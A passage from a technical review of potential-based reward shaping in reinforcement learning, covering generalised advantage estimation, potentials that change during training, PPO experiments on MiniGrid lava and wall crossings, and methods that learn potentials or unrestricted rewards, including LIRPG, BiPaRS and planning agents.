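which is positive if the step went better than the critic predicted. In place of the return, it uses the sum of the current and later errors, with the error l steps ahead weighted by (γλ)^l. The number λ lies between 0 and 1. This method is called generalised advantage estimation.

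Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that a learner with shaping and the critic V − Φ has exactly the same errors as a learner without shaping and the critic V:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

With a neural network, shaping is equivalent to permanently adding Φ to the critic's output. Suppose one learner has shaping and a critic network that outputs N(s), while another has no shaping and a critic that outputs N(s) + Φ(s), where training does not change Φ. Both have the same errors, so if they start with the same weights and random numbers, their weights change identically throughout training. There may be no choice of starting weights that has the same effect as adding Φ.

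As in the tabular case, the match depends on how the program treats final states and time limits. It is also exact only if the program does not rescale the rewards. Many PPO programs divide each reward by a running estimate of the spread of returns. Shaping changes that spread, and therefore also changes the size of the task reward that the learner receives.

A critic also allows gains that Property 1 rules out for learners that use complete returns. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error 40 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.09. A distant goal therefore has little direct influence on an early action until the critic has learned that the states in between are valuable. A good potential supplies those values from the start. If λ is 1 and episodes run to their end, the critic is again only a baseline and this advantage disappears.

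*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced generalized advantage estimation and describes it as reward shaping. If the potential is the critic's estimate V, the shaped rewards are the errors δ, and summing them with the smaller discount factor γλ gives the method's advantage estimate. Heuristic-guided learning shortens the horizon in the same way, but uses the designer's guess instead of a critic.

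Whether V − Φ is easier to learn than V depends on what the network can observe. Suppose two squares have potentials of −0.9 and −0.3 but look identical to an agent that sees only its surroundings, so the critic has to give both the same value.

- If the true values are 0.2 and 0.8, a critic without shaping can do no better than 0.5 for both, an error of 0.3. With shaping, the values to learn are 1.1 and 1.1, and the error can be zero.
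- If the true values are 0.5 and 0.6, the smallest error without shaping is 0.05. With shaping, the values to learn are 1.4 and 0.9, and the error is at least 0.25.

In the first case, the potential gives the critic information that is missing from the agent's observations. In the second, it adds a difference that the critic cannot observe and so cannot remove.

*SUAF* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a learner that approximates the advantages of actions (their Q-values minus the state's value) with a limited set of features. Shaping leaves the exact advantages unchanged but can increase or reduce the approximation error. The error is zero if Φ equals the policy's value, which the learner would first have to estimate. For any other potential, only the part of its error that affects the credit given to actions matters, so a potential that predicts values more accurately is not necessarily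 more useful.

### Potentials that change during training

A learned potential usually changes while the agent trains. Devlin and Kudenko showed how to keep the optimal policies in this case. The shaping reward for moving from s, where the agent arrived at time t, to s′, where it arrives at time t′, is

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

Each state's potential is its value when the agent arrived there. The agent receives this potential on entering the state and gives back the same amount on leaving, so the terms still cancel along a run and only −Φ(s₀, t₀) remains. If the program looked up the new potential of s on departure, and that potential had risen from 1 to 3 during the agent's stay, the agent would lose 2, and nothing later in the run would cancel that loss.

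The earlier example with states A and B shows why no starting Q-table can reproduce the effect of such a potential. When L moved from A (potential 0.5) to B (potential 1), the action it tried ended with a value of 0.2, and an untried action had a value of 0. Suppose the potential of B had risen to 2 before L arrived. The shaping reward for the move is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3, and with a step size of 0.5 the value of the action rises to 0.65. L′, whose table contains the old potentials, still ends with 0.7 for the tried action and 0.5 for an untried one. With a temperature of 0.1, L repeats the action more than 99% of the time and L′ only 88%. Resetting L′'s table whenever the potential changes does not help, because it erases what L′ has learned.

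A changing potential can thus steer exploration throughout training, which a starting table cannot do. Fixed potentials are a special case of changing ones, so the best potential-based reward lets a learner learn at least as fast as the best starting table does. Allowing the potential to change can therefore reduce the learning speed lost to the restriction, and cannot increase it.

To test the guarantee, Devlin and Kudenko used potentials that never converged. A tabular Q-learner had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. In one version, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potential lay between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. In all versions, over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, agents learned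 the 41-step route. The shaped agents took longer to learn it than those without shaping, as expected, because the potentials contained no useful knowledge.

The guarantee concerns the ranking of policies, and its proof does not cover several common practices. Bahrpeyma notes that if the potential depends on the learner's value estimates, the theorem applies to a larger process whose states include those estimates. He warns against assuming that it also holds for the original task.

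Replay buffers raise another problem because learners that use them, such as deep Q-networks, store past transitions and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose the learner stored the move from A to B with a shaping reward of 0.4, and the potentials of A and B have since risen from 0.5 and 1 to 1.5 and 2. If it updates only the arrival term, the reward becomes 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3, and the shaping rewards no longer cancel. If it updates both terms, the reward is 0.9 × 2 − 1.5 = 0.3, which is ordinary shaping with the current potential. According to Bahrpeyma, the second method is sound at any one moment, but the learner faces a sequence of different shaped tasks, and the theorem does not establish whether a neural network will learn well from targets that keep moving.

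Recent methods nevertheless rely on the guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites it as the reason a potential can keep improving throughout training without biasing the agent towards suboptimal policies. Bahrpeyma treats the reported invariance of potentials learned with vision-language models as a claim that still needs checking.

### Two potentials for PPO

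Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured these effects with PPO. They published their conditions, measures and statistical tests before running the experiments, and changed only the reward between conditions. The agent had to cross a 9 by 9 grid in MiniGrid, a set of simple navigation tasks. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening lies between the start and the goal. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of 0. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and episodes stop after 324 steps.

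The agent had no memory and saw only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares. The program drew a new map for every episode. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The program divided each distance by its starting value, so each potential was −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. It computed both potentials from the full map, which the agent never saw.

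They trained ten agents per condition for 3 million steps each, 160 runs in all. The table gives the average area under the success curve, which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds from the start, and, in brackets, the number of runs that ended with a success rate below 10%.

| Reward | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) |
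| Straight-line potential | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Plain distance bonus | 0.00 (10) | not run | 0.00 (10) | not run |

In LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat the task reward alone by 0.27 with the larger view and by 0.35 with the smaller one. The first result is borderline (p = 0.0499 after correction for the number of comparisons), and the second is clearer (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference with either view.

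The failures of the agents trained without shaping suggest why. Early on, most were deaths, but after about 100,000 steps the agents mostly ran out of time, and 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the agent had crossed the lava, so their problem was finding the opening. With the larger view, agents trained with the shortest-path potential ran out of time before crossing in 6% of the final test episodes, against 23% for the straight-line potential, which can reward moving straight towards the lava. In SimpleCrossing the task reward alone was enough, so neither potential helped much.

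As in the corridor, computing the potential that helped takes about as much knowledge as solving the task, because it requires the full map of every new layout. The potential that needs only the goal's coordinates did not help.

### Deaths in lava

Both potentials increased deaths early in training. Every square has a negative potential, and a final state must have a potential of zero, so stepping into lava earns a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s). Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for stepping towards the goal.

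This advantage disappears over a whole episode because runs that end in lava and runs that end at the goal collect the same discounted total of shaping rewards, so lava is never the best choice. Early in training, the agent cannot detect this because its critic has not yet learned the value of the remaining steps. The share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps was as follows.

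| Reward | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% |

The equivalence offers another explanation. A critic with negative potentials added to its output starts with negative value estimates for every square, so an ending worth 0 looks like an improvement.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of squares next to lava by a further 0.118. The agents learned no faster, and 56.3% of the early episodes ended in lava. This is unsurprising, because the agent loses 0.118 (slightly less after discounting) when it enters such a square and recovers it when it steps into the lava, so the change made the fatal step even more attractive. Unlike an unrestricted reward, a potential cannot attach a lasting penalty to an ending. In tasks where mistakes during training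 are harmful, this is a drawback of the restriction that learning speed does not measure.

### Runs that never learned

With the smaller view, three of the ten agents trained with the shortest-path potential in SimpleCrossing never learned the task and went round in loops until the time limit. All ten agents trained without shaping learned the task.

One suspect was a side effect of discounting. The shaping reward splits into two parts:

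γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The first term measures progress, and the second is a reward added at every step, which is positive when the potential is negative. With γ = 0.99, an agent that turns on the spot at the start therefore receives 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over a full episode. In the three failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more total reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

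These totals ignore discounting. With discounting, waiting at the start for the whole episode earns 0.96 in shaping rewards, while reaching the goal earns 1 plus the task reward, so an agent that maximised the discounted return would not wait.

To test the explanation, they raised the potential by 1 in every square but left final states at zero, a constant shift like the one Müller and Kudenko recommend for tabular learners. The agent then receives a small penalty for standing still. Two of ten agents still never learned, and the average area under the curve was 0.61, about the same as before. The shaping reward per step therefore cannot be the whole cause.

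They suggest two other explanations, both untested. The critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from such a small view, or the rescaling of rewards may distort the shaping. The shift would also have made stepping into lava a loss, but they tested it only in SimpleCrossing. They chose this experiment after seeing the failures and treat it as exploratory.

They also tested for a general effect of how much the agent sees. As planned, they compared how many steps agents needed to reach the goal after crossing the line, and found no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less.

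### The same signal without the subtraction

The plain distance bonus rewarded the agent for each reduction in its straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. All 20 agents trained with it failed. An agent can collect a discounted total of about 2.0 by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares, turning round each time, whereas the task reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. The trained agents looped in almost every test episode, as the bicycle had done.

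The potential-based version of the same signal did not help, but it let most agents learn. The comparison shows how much a carelessly designed reward outside the potential-based form can harm learning. It does not measure how much learning speed is lost by the restriction, because nobody searched for the best unrestricted reward.

The experiments also covered only two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, which came from a public collection and was not tuned for any of the rewards. The potentials came from a map that the agents could not see, so the results combine the effect of the extra information with the effect of the form in which the agents received it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not run an experiment to separate these effects, such as one that gives the shortest-path distance directly to the critic.

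## How potentials and unrestricted rewards are learned from experience

The shortest-path potential that helped PPO cross the lava came from a full map of every layout. Without such a map, a program has to learn the extra reward from experience, either on earlier tasks or on the current one. Programs that learn potentials usually estimate the value of each state, because V∗ is a good potential for many learners. No value function determines what an unrestricted reward should be, so programs learn this kind of reward by adjusting it to increase the task reward the trained agent earns.

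### A potential learned from many related tasks

In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a potential on a set of related tasks and used it on new tasks of the same kind. The tasks had to share their states but could have different actions.

They aimed for V∗ because of what it does to the immediate reward. With Φ = V∗, the average shaped reward for action a in state s is

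average of [R + γV∗(s′)] − V∗(s) = Q∗(s, a) − max Q∗(s, a′).

With V∗ as the potential, the shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so the learner can judge an action from its immediate reward. Zou and colleagues concluded that V∗ is the optimal potential for learning efficiency, but their proof supports only a weaker claim. In the ten-square corridor, the agent reached the goal in 37.5 steps when the potential was V∗ lowered by 0.01, compared with 51.9 steps for V∗ itself. When actions have random effects, the shaped reward also follows this pattern only on average. If an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, and γ is 0.9, the optimal action earns a shaped reward of 0.45 half the time and −0.45 the other half.

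To estimate V∗, they used a neural network with two outputs, a state value V(s) and an advantage A(s, a) for each action, which it combines as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, a′).

The highest Q-value in a state then always equals V(s), so as the Q-values approach their optimal values, V approaches V∗. Training runs in two loops:

1. The program samples a batch of tasks. In each one, the agent collects experience with the shared network, and a copy of the network takes one Q-learning step on that experience.
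2. The program moves the shared network's Q-values towards those of the adapted copies.

The second loop only improves the shared network as a starting estimate of the values in each task. It does not score agents on how fast they learn, so it is not the bilevel search that defines S₁. Also, if the state does not identify the task, the same potential is used for every task, so a state worth 0.2 in one task and 0.8 in another gets a potential near 0.5.

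On a new task, the designer can use V as a fixed potential for any learner, or keep adapting the whole network. An adapting learner repeatedly updates the advantages by Q-learning with the shaped reward, then moves V(s) towards V(s) + max A(s, a), so the potential changes during training. If V(s) is 0.5 and the best action's advantage has risen to 0.2, V(s) moves towards 0.7.

They tested both uses on Cart Pole with pole lengths drawn at random between 0.25 and 5, after 500 rounds of training on ten tasks each. The agent does not observe the pole's length, so the potential has to be a compromise between lengths. On 40 new poles, the adapting learner reached the maximum return of 200 after 4 gradient steps. MAML, a standard method that adapts a shared network by ordinary gradient steps, needed 8 from the same starting weights. This comparison gives little evidence about the potential, because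 the first update's error equals the ordinary Q-learning error for Q = V + A, by the same algebra as in Wiewiora's proof. The faster learner therefore has no extra information and gains only from splitting its updates between the two outputs.

The fixed potential gives a cleaner test because the learner starts from random weights and gets prior knowledge only through the shaping reward. A deep Q-network reached 200 with the potential but had not reached it without shaping by the end of the test. The potential also sped up DDPG on a version of Cart Pole with continuous forces, although the potential came from tasks with only two possible actions. The results were similar on grid maps with random starts, goals and obstacles, where the learned values rose towards the goal on maps not used in training. None of these learning curves includes the experience from the earlier tasks.

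Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020) extended the idea in *HMRL* to environments whose observations differ, such as first-person and overhead views of the same kind of maze. Their potential takes a description of the state that the environments share, for example the coordinates of the agent and the target. They fitted it to the returns that agents collected in the training tasks. In a hallway task, agents learned faster with this potential than with one computed from each environment's own observations.

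On a new hallway map, the transferred potential peaked away from the target, and agents with the first-person view tended to detour towards that peak. After further training on the new map, the false peak disappeared and the agents took a shorter route.

### The agent's own value estimate as the potential

With a single task there are no earlier tasks to learn from. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate of V∗ instead. At each training step the potential is

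Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a),

where the constant η sets its size. The change takes one line of code in an existing Q-learning program and needs no extra experience.

Because the potential changes as the agent learns, Adamczyk and colleagues had to prove that learning still converges. For a table of Q-values and exact updates, it does if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The Q-values converge to

Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s) · η/(1 + η).

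The subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't change which action is best. The upper limit on η is about 0.053 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

Their experiments on 40 Atari games went far beyond that limit, with η = 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. A value of 0.5 meets the condition only if γ is below 1/3, and values of 1 or more violate it for every discount factor. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may still succeed when it is violated, but the proof does not explain the results. The best setting over all games was η ≈ 2, which improved the median score over 10 million steps.

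For each game, Adamczyk and colleagues also compared the best of the six values with the baseline, using five runs per value. This favours their method, because even if shaping had no effect, the best of six five-run averages would beat the baseline by about 1.3 standard errors on average.

The update suggests where some of the gain may come from. When the agent takes the action it currently prefers, Q(s, a) equals V(s), and the error becomes

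r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − (1 + η)V(s) = (1 + η) [ r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

For these actions, η = 2 has the same effect as tripling the step size and dividing the task reward by three. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a better step size, which a designer could set without any shaping.

The method can also slow learning because it amplifies errors in the agent's value estimates. Overestimating the value of the next state by 1 raises the target by 0.9 without shaping and by 2.7 with η = 2. The potential also contains only what the agent has already learned. In the ten-square corridor, with a table that starts at zero, the potential is zero everywhere until the first success, which still takes 2,046 steps on average. A potential from other tasks could shorten that search, but this one can speed up learning only after the agent has found a reward.

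### Adjusting a reward through the policy update

Learning an unrestricted reward requires estimating how a change in the reward would change the agent's performance. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) derived a gradient for this in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* and called their method LIRPG. They built on a framework that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2009, which defines the best learned reward for a given agent as the one that leads it to collect the most task reward. An agent with limited memory or training time may do better under a reward that changes the optimal policy, so the framework does not require the learned reward to preserve that policy.

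The agent has a policy with weights w, and the learned reward F_θ(s, a) has parameters θ. After an episode, the method first updates the policy on the sum of both rewards, as in an ordinary policy-gradient step:

w′ = w + α Σₜ ψ(sₜ, aₜ) [ Gₜ + Σ γ^(i−t) F_θ(sᵢ, aᵢ) ].

The inner sum runs over all steps i from t onwards, and Gₜ is the return on the task reward alone. Only the last term contains θ, so the new weights depend on the reward parameters by

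dw′/dθ = α Σₜ ψ(sₜ, aₜ) Σ γ^(i−t) dF_θ(sᵢ, aᵢ)/dθ.

Let J be the expected task return of the new policy. By the chain rule,

dJ/dθ = (dJ/dw′) · (dw′/dθ),

and the method moves θ a small step in this direction. The factor dJ/dw′ is an ordinary policy gradient on the task reward. Estimating it properly would take a new episode under the new policy. To save experience, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and multiply each term by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's.

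The earlier example of a state with two equally likely actions shows how the method changes the learned rewards. The returns were 0.4 after right and 0.2 after left, and the average update to w was 0.05, which made right more likely. A higher learned reward would have increased w more after right and decreased it more after left, so the method raises F(right) and lowers F(left). Once these reach 0.1 and −0.1, the returns are 0.5 and 0.1, and the average update doubles to 0.1. Doubling the step size would have had the same effect in this one state, but learned rewards can strengthen the updates in some states and leave others unchanged.

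When the learner uses complete returns, this gradient contains almost no information about a potential, because potential-based shaping leaves the average policy update unchanged. Φ therefore has no effect on the average w′ or, for small step sizes, on the average task return. Learning potentials for such a learner requires another signal, such as the value estimates that Zou and colleagues used.

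Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games with A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic. Over 50 million steps, agents with the learned reward outperformed agents trained only on the game score in all 15 games, and by more than ten per cent of the human score in 9. They also beat agents that received a constant bonus for every step they survived, except in Space Invaders and Asterix. However, Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 settings of the reward learner in each game and reported the best, while the baseline kept its default settings.

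The tests on simulated robots are better evidence because they used the same settings throughout. The program withheld the task reward and delivered it every 20 steps, which made it harder to tell which movements produced the reward. Over ten runs of a million steps each, PPO learned faster with the learned reward on four of the five robots and more slowly on the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. When Zheng and colleagues trained the policy on the learned reward alone, performance was about the same in three of the five tasks, worse in one and better in one. The learned reward therefore contained much of the information in the task reward.

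### Learning how much of a supplied reward to use

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a shaping reward f that the designer has already written. Their method, BiPaRS, learns a weight z for each state and action and trains the agent on

R(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a).

The weights can be negative, so the method can reverse a harmful reward. An outer loop adjusts the weights, z, to raise the task return, and Hu and colleagues give three ways to estimate its gradient. The first feeds the weights into the policy as an extra input and differentiates through that input. The second differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does. The third also tracks how earlier updates depended on the weights.

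BiPaRS falls between learned potentials and unrestricted rewards. It cannot add reward where the shaping reward f is zero, but if f is nonzero everywhere, the weights z can turn it into any reward for states and actions. Even a potential-based f is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy once the weights differ between states. Suppose states A and B have potentials 0.5 and 1, and γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B earns 0.4 and moving back earns −0.55, for a discounted total of −0.095. With a weight of 1 on the first move and ½ on the second, the total is 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.275 = 0.1525, and an agent that repeats the trip forever collects a discounted total of about 0.8. The outer loop lowers such weights only after the agent's task return has fallen. Using a single weight for all states avoids this problem, because a potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential.

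In a sparse version of Cart Pole, the shaping reward f gave good advice, adding 0.1 for each push that reduced the pole's tilt. With two possible actions, PPO alone kept the pole up for about 170 of 200 steps, and every form of shaping raised this to nearly 200, including adding f without weights. Learned weights made a difference when Hu and colleagues reversed the advice and gave −0.1 for the same pushes. Agents that used this reward without learned weights performed poorly throughout. In the task with continuous forces, two versions of BiPaRS learned negative weights and kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to what PPO achieved without shaping. New agents that used the learned weights from the start learned faster and ended with better policies than PPO alone.

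BiPaRS can weight a supplied reward differently in different states, but this extra freedom can slow learning. When the reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a baseline with one weight for all states learned faster than BiPaRS. The baseline did worse only when the right weight depended on the state, because the reward was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left.

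### Rewards that depend on the agent's history

The learned rewards in LIRPG depend on the current state and action and score the agent one episode at a time. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) removes both limits. It trains the reward over many "lifetimes", each starting with a random policy and a new task and lasting many episodes. The outer loop maximises the task reward an agent collects over its whole lifetime. A recurrent network computes the learned reward from everything that has happened in the lifetime so far, and the policy trains only on that reward.

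A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through. The method therefore tracks the effect of the reward through a limited number of updates and uses a second network to estimate the task reward the agent will collect in the rest of its life.

One of their grid worlds has three objects, A, B and C, with new random values in each lifetime: A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. An agent that tries A and C once each and then keeps to the better one earns about 0.40 per episode from then on. The learned reward produced the second behaviour. It was positive for visiting A and C in the first episodes, then only for visiting the better of the two, and it was negative for B throughout.

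The other tasks required different kinds of exploration:

- The goal was in an unknown place that stayed the same for 200 episodes. The learned reward paid for visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and after that only for returning to it. Two standard exploration bonuses, based on visit counts and prediction errors, tended to keep the agent exploring after it had found the goal.
- The agent had to fetch a key before it could open a box, and all positions changed in every episode. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward came close to a hand-designed, near-optimal strategy.
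- The values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. Shortly before each swap, the learned reward became negative for the current behaviour. This made the policy more random, and the agent adapted faster.

When Zheng and colleagues restricted the reward network to the current step, performance fell in all of these tasks. Scoring each episode separately also lowered performance in the three tasks with objects. An episode spent on A may earn less than one spent on C, so this kind of scoring penalises the episode spent on A even when it gives the agent useful information.

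The learned reward can also train agents that were not used in the outer loop. It still worked when the meanings of the actions were swapped or diagonal moves were added, and a Q-learning agent could use a reward that had trained only policy-gradient agents. But with the original actions, RL², a recurrent policy that carries over what to do instead of what to aim for, performed better because it did not have to start from a random policy.

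### Why a fixed potential cannot reward novelty

A fixed potential over states gives the same reward for a given move on the first visit as on the hundredth. It therefore cannot reward a state for being new, or stop rewarding exploration once the agent has found the goal.

An optimistic potential can still lead a tabular learner to seek out new places, but the Q-table records where the agent has been, and the reward stays the same. A policy-gradient learner that uses complete returns has no such table, so a potential does not lead it to explore.

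Letting the potential depend on the agent's history helps only in part. Suppose each new square has a potential of 1 and each old one a potential of 0, and the agent gives back on leaving a square the potential it received on entering. With γ = 0.9, an agent that visits three new squares and then returns to an old one collects the following:

| Move | Bonus of 1 per new square | Potential of 1 for new squares |
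|---|---|---|
| Old square to first new square | 1 | 0.9 |
| First to second new square | 1 | −0.1 |
| Second to third new square | 1 | −0.1 |
| Third new square to an old one | 0 | −1 |
| Discounted total | 2.71 | 0 |

At every step, the potential makes a new square 0.9 better than an old one, so it can steer a learner that judges actions by their immediate rewards. But exploring and staying put are equally good to a learner that judges them by complete returns. The bonus encourages both kinds of learner to explore, but it can also keep the agent exploring when it should be heading for the goal. In the task with the hidden goal, the learned reward avoided this by no longer rewarding exploration after the agent found the goal, which the network could do because its memory included that moment.

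For the same reason, no potential can give an agent extra reward for the information it gains by trying object A. Each visit ends the episode, and final states must have a potential of zero, so the shaping rewards have the same discounted total whichever object the agent chooses. The choice between A and C therefore depends on the task reward and the learner's own exploration.

### Treating the learner as a black box

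Differentiating through policy updates takes a lot of computation, and it is impossible if the agent uses the learned signal in a way that has no gradient. An outer loop can avoid gradients. Hu and colleagues cite a population-based method that learned rewards for important game events and reached human-level play in the video game Quake III's capture-the-flag mode.

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, treat the reward function as a second agent. Its action at each step is the reward it gives the first agent, and its own reward is the task return the first agent then collects. They train this second agent with PPO, so the method doesn't depend on knowing how the first agent learns. The drawback is a noisier training signal, because the second agent has to discover by trial and error how each reward affects the first agent's learning.

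The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In each of three tasks (reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button), the reward function was trained on 50 variations and tested on 50 new ones. In each test, a new agent started from random weights and had 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn the task. The learned reward could use only sparse information about the task, namely a positive signal on success and a penalty of 0.2 for a failed episode.

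After 4,000 steps, agents trained with the learned reward succeeded more often in all three tasks than agents trained with Meta-World's hand-designed shaped reward. Agents trained directly on the sparse reward made little or no progress. The learned reward worked as well on the new variations as on those used in training.

The comparison does not count the data used to learn the reward. Each update of the reward function used data from 30 agents, or at least 120,000 steps, against 4,000 for a test agent. The outer loop also used the shaped rewards of the training tasks, although the learned reward did not receive them as input. An agent trained on the shaped reward had no earlier experience. The result therefore shows that experience from related tasks can produce a better reward than a designer's for short training runs, but not that the advantage comes from dropping the potential-based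 restriction. Pappalardo and colleagues ran the learned reward with three random seeds and the other rewards with five.

The benefit also depended on how similar the tasks were. In a harder test, the reward function was trained on ten kinds of task, such as opening a window and pushing a puck, and then used to train new agents on five other kinds. The agents still improved, but they succeeded much less often than on the training tasks. A learned advantage function, which scores each action directly and leaves less for the agent's algorithm to work out, did slightly better than the learned reward on some tasks but had the same weakness on new kinds of task.

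### Scoring the reward before or after learning has finished

More recent work continues on both learned potentials and learned unrestricted rewards. The 2026 paper on potentials guided by vision-language models belongs to the first line, and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) studies the second theoretically. It considers a reward with adjustable parameters and an inner learner whose objective includes a bonus for randomness in the policy, and it scores the reward by the policy that solves the inner learner's problem.

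What the outer loop scores matters when the aim is faster learning. A potential does not change the solution of the inner problem, so if the outer loop scores only the final policy, every potential gets the same score, however much it speeds up learning. Hu and colleagues also define their bilevel problem in terms of the final policy, but their algorithm updates the weights after each round of policy training, long before the policy has converged. LIRPG scores the reward after a single update, which favours quick gains over slow ones. A score over the agent's whole lifetime comes closest to the area under the learning curve, but takes the most computation.

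## Experiments that compare potential-based and unrestricted learned rewards

Researchers have mostly tested learned potentials and learned unrestricted rewards against learners without shaping, or against methods that differ in several other ways. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) came closest to changing only the form of the reward. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, they used one algorithm to adjust either a potential or an unrestricted reward for the same agent.

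### Potentials in a planning agent

The agent in this experiment plans instead of learning Q-values. Before each move, it uses a model of the task to simulate a tree of possible futures up to H steps ahead, then favours the move with the best simulated return. Because the tree stops after H steps, designers often add an estimate L(s) of the value of each leaf, the last state in a simulated future. Chess programs have long used such estimates.

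Sorg and colleagues proved that these leaf values are equivalent to a potential. If U is the task return over H simulated steps, leaf values change it to

U + γ^H L(s_H),

while shaping with Φ = L changes it to

U + γ^H L(s_H) − L(s₀).

Every simulated future starts in the current state s₀, so the last term is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the choice of move. A planner's leaf values therefore serve the same role as a Q-learner's initial Q-table.

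An unrestricted reward can do everything that leaf values can, and more. Suppose two routes lead from A to D in two steps, one through B and one through C, and neither earns a task reward. Any potential gives both routes the same total, −L(A) + γ²L(D), whereas an unrestricted reward can favour the route through B.

Whether this freedom helps depends on the planner's errors. If the planner builds the complete tree with exact probabilities, its only error comes from the tree's limited depth. Setting the leaf values L to V∗ corrects this error completely, so the best unrestricted reward does no better than the best potential.

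Practical planners also make errors inside the tree. Sparse Sampling, for example, tries each action only C times in each simulated state. Suppose a state has two actions, each of which leads to an outcome worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. With C = 2, the estimate for each action is 0, ½ or 1, and the higher estimate averages about 0.69, although the state is worth only 0.5. The planner therefore tends to prefer this state to one that is certain to be worth 0.6. Ignoring discounting, a penalty of 0.1 for entering the noisy state lowers its average estimate to 0.59 and corrects the preference. A potential-based reward cannot impose this penalty, because it adds the 0.1 back when the simulated route leaves the state. Lower leaf values could also correct the preference, but they would affect every other route that ends in the same leaves.

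UCT, another common planner, simulates N complete routes and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. Its early routes contain many poor moves, which may make a good first move look bad. An unrestricted reward can still give such a route some credit for the good move, but a potential-based reward would later subtract that credit.

### Two forms of reward in the marble maze

Sorg and colleagues tested these predictions on random 5 by 5 mazes with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It returned to the start after reaching the goal or falling into a pit. It learned a model of the maze from experience.

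The outer loop was PGRD (policy gradient for reward design). The agent chose actions at random, with higher probabilities for those the planner valued more, so PGRD could calculate how each reward parameter affected those probabilities. After each real step, PGRD adjusted the parameters to increase the task reward. The potential was a table with one number for each of the 25 states. The unrestricted reward had one number for each combination of state, action and next state, of which at most 300 could occur. Both forms started with no shaping, and Sorg and colleagues tuned PGRD's learning rate separately for each form and planning depth.

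In the Sparse Sampling experiment (C = 2), moves failed 20% of the time. Agents with unrestricted rewards earned more task reward per step than agents with potentials at every depth from 1 to 4, over about 120,000 steps and 100 trials. In the UCT experiment (N = 100), Sorg and colleagues removed the random failures to isolate the effect of poor simulated moves. Unrestricted rewards brought agents close to optimal behaviour at all tested depths, up to 15, over about 60,000 steps and 50 trials. Potentials helped less as the tree became deeper.

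The two forms shared an outer loop, a planner and a starting point, and the agent learned its reward during the same steps that counted towards its score. The result is therefore the best available evidence that the restriction can slow an agent down. In the Sparse Sampling test, however, Sorg and colleagues also learned potentials with SARSA(λ), an ordinary value-learning method, and those agents did better than the ones whose potentials came from PGRD. PGRD therefore did not find the best potentials, and the gap between its two forms is larger than the loss caused by the restriction. Agents with unrestricted rewards still did better than those with SARSA(λ) potentials.

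V∗ is not always the best potential for a planner. At depth 5, UCT did better with the potential that PGRD found than with V∗, which corrects for ignoring rewards beyond the search depth but not for errors within the search tree.

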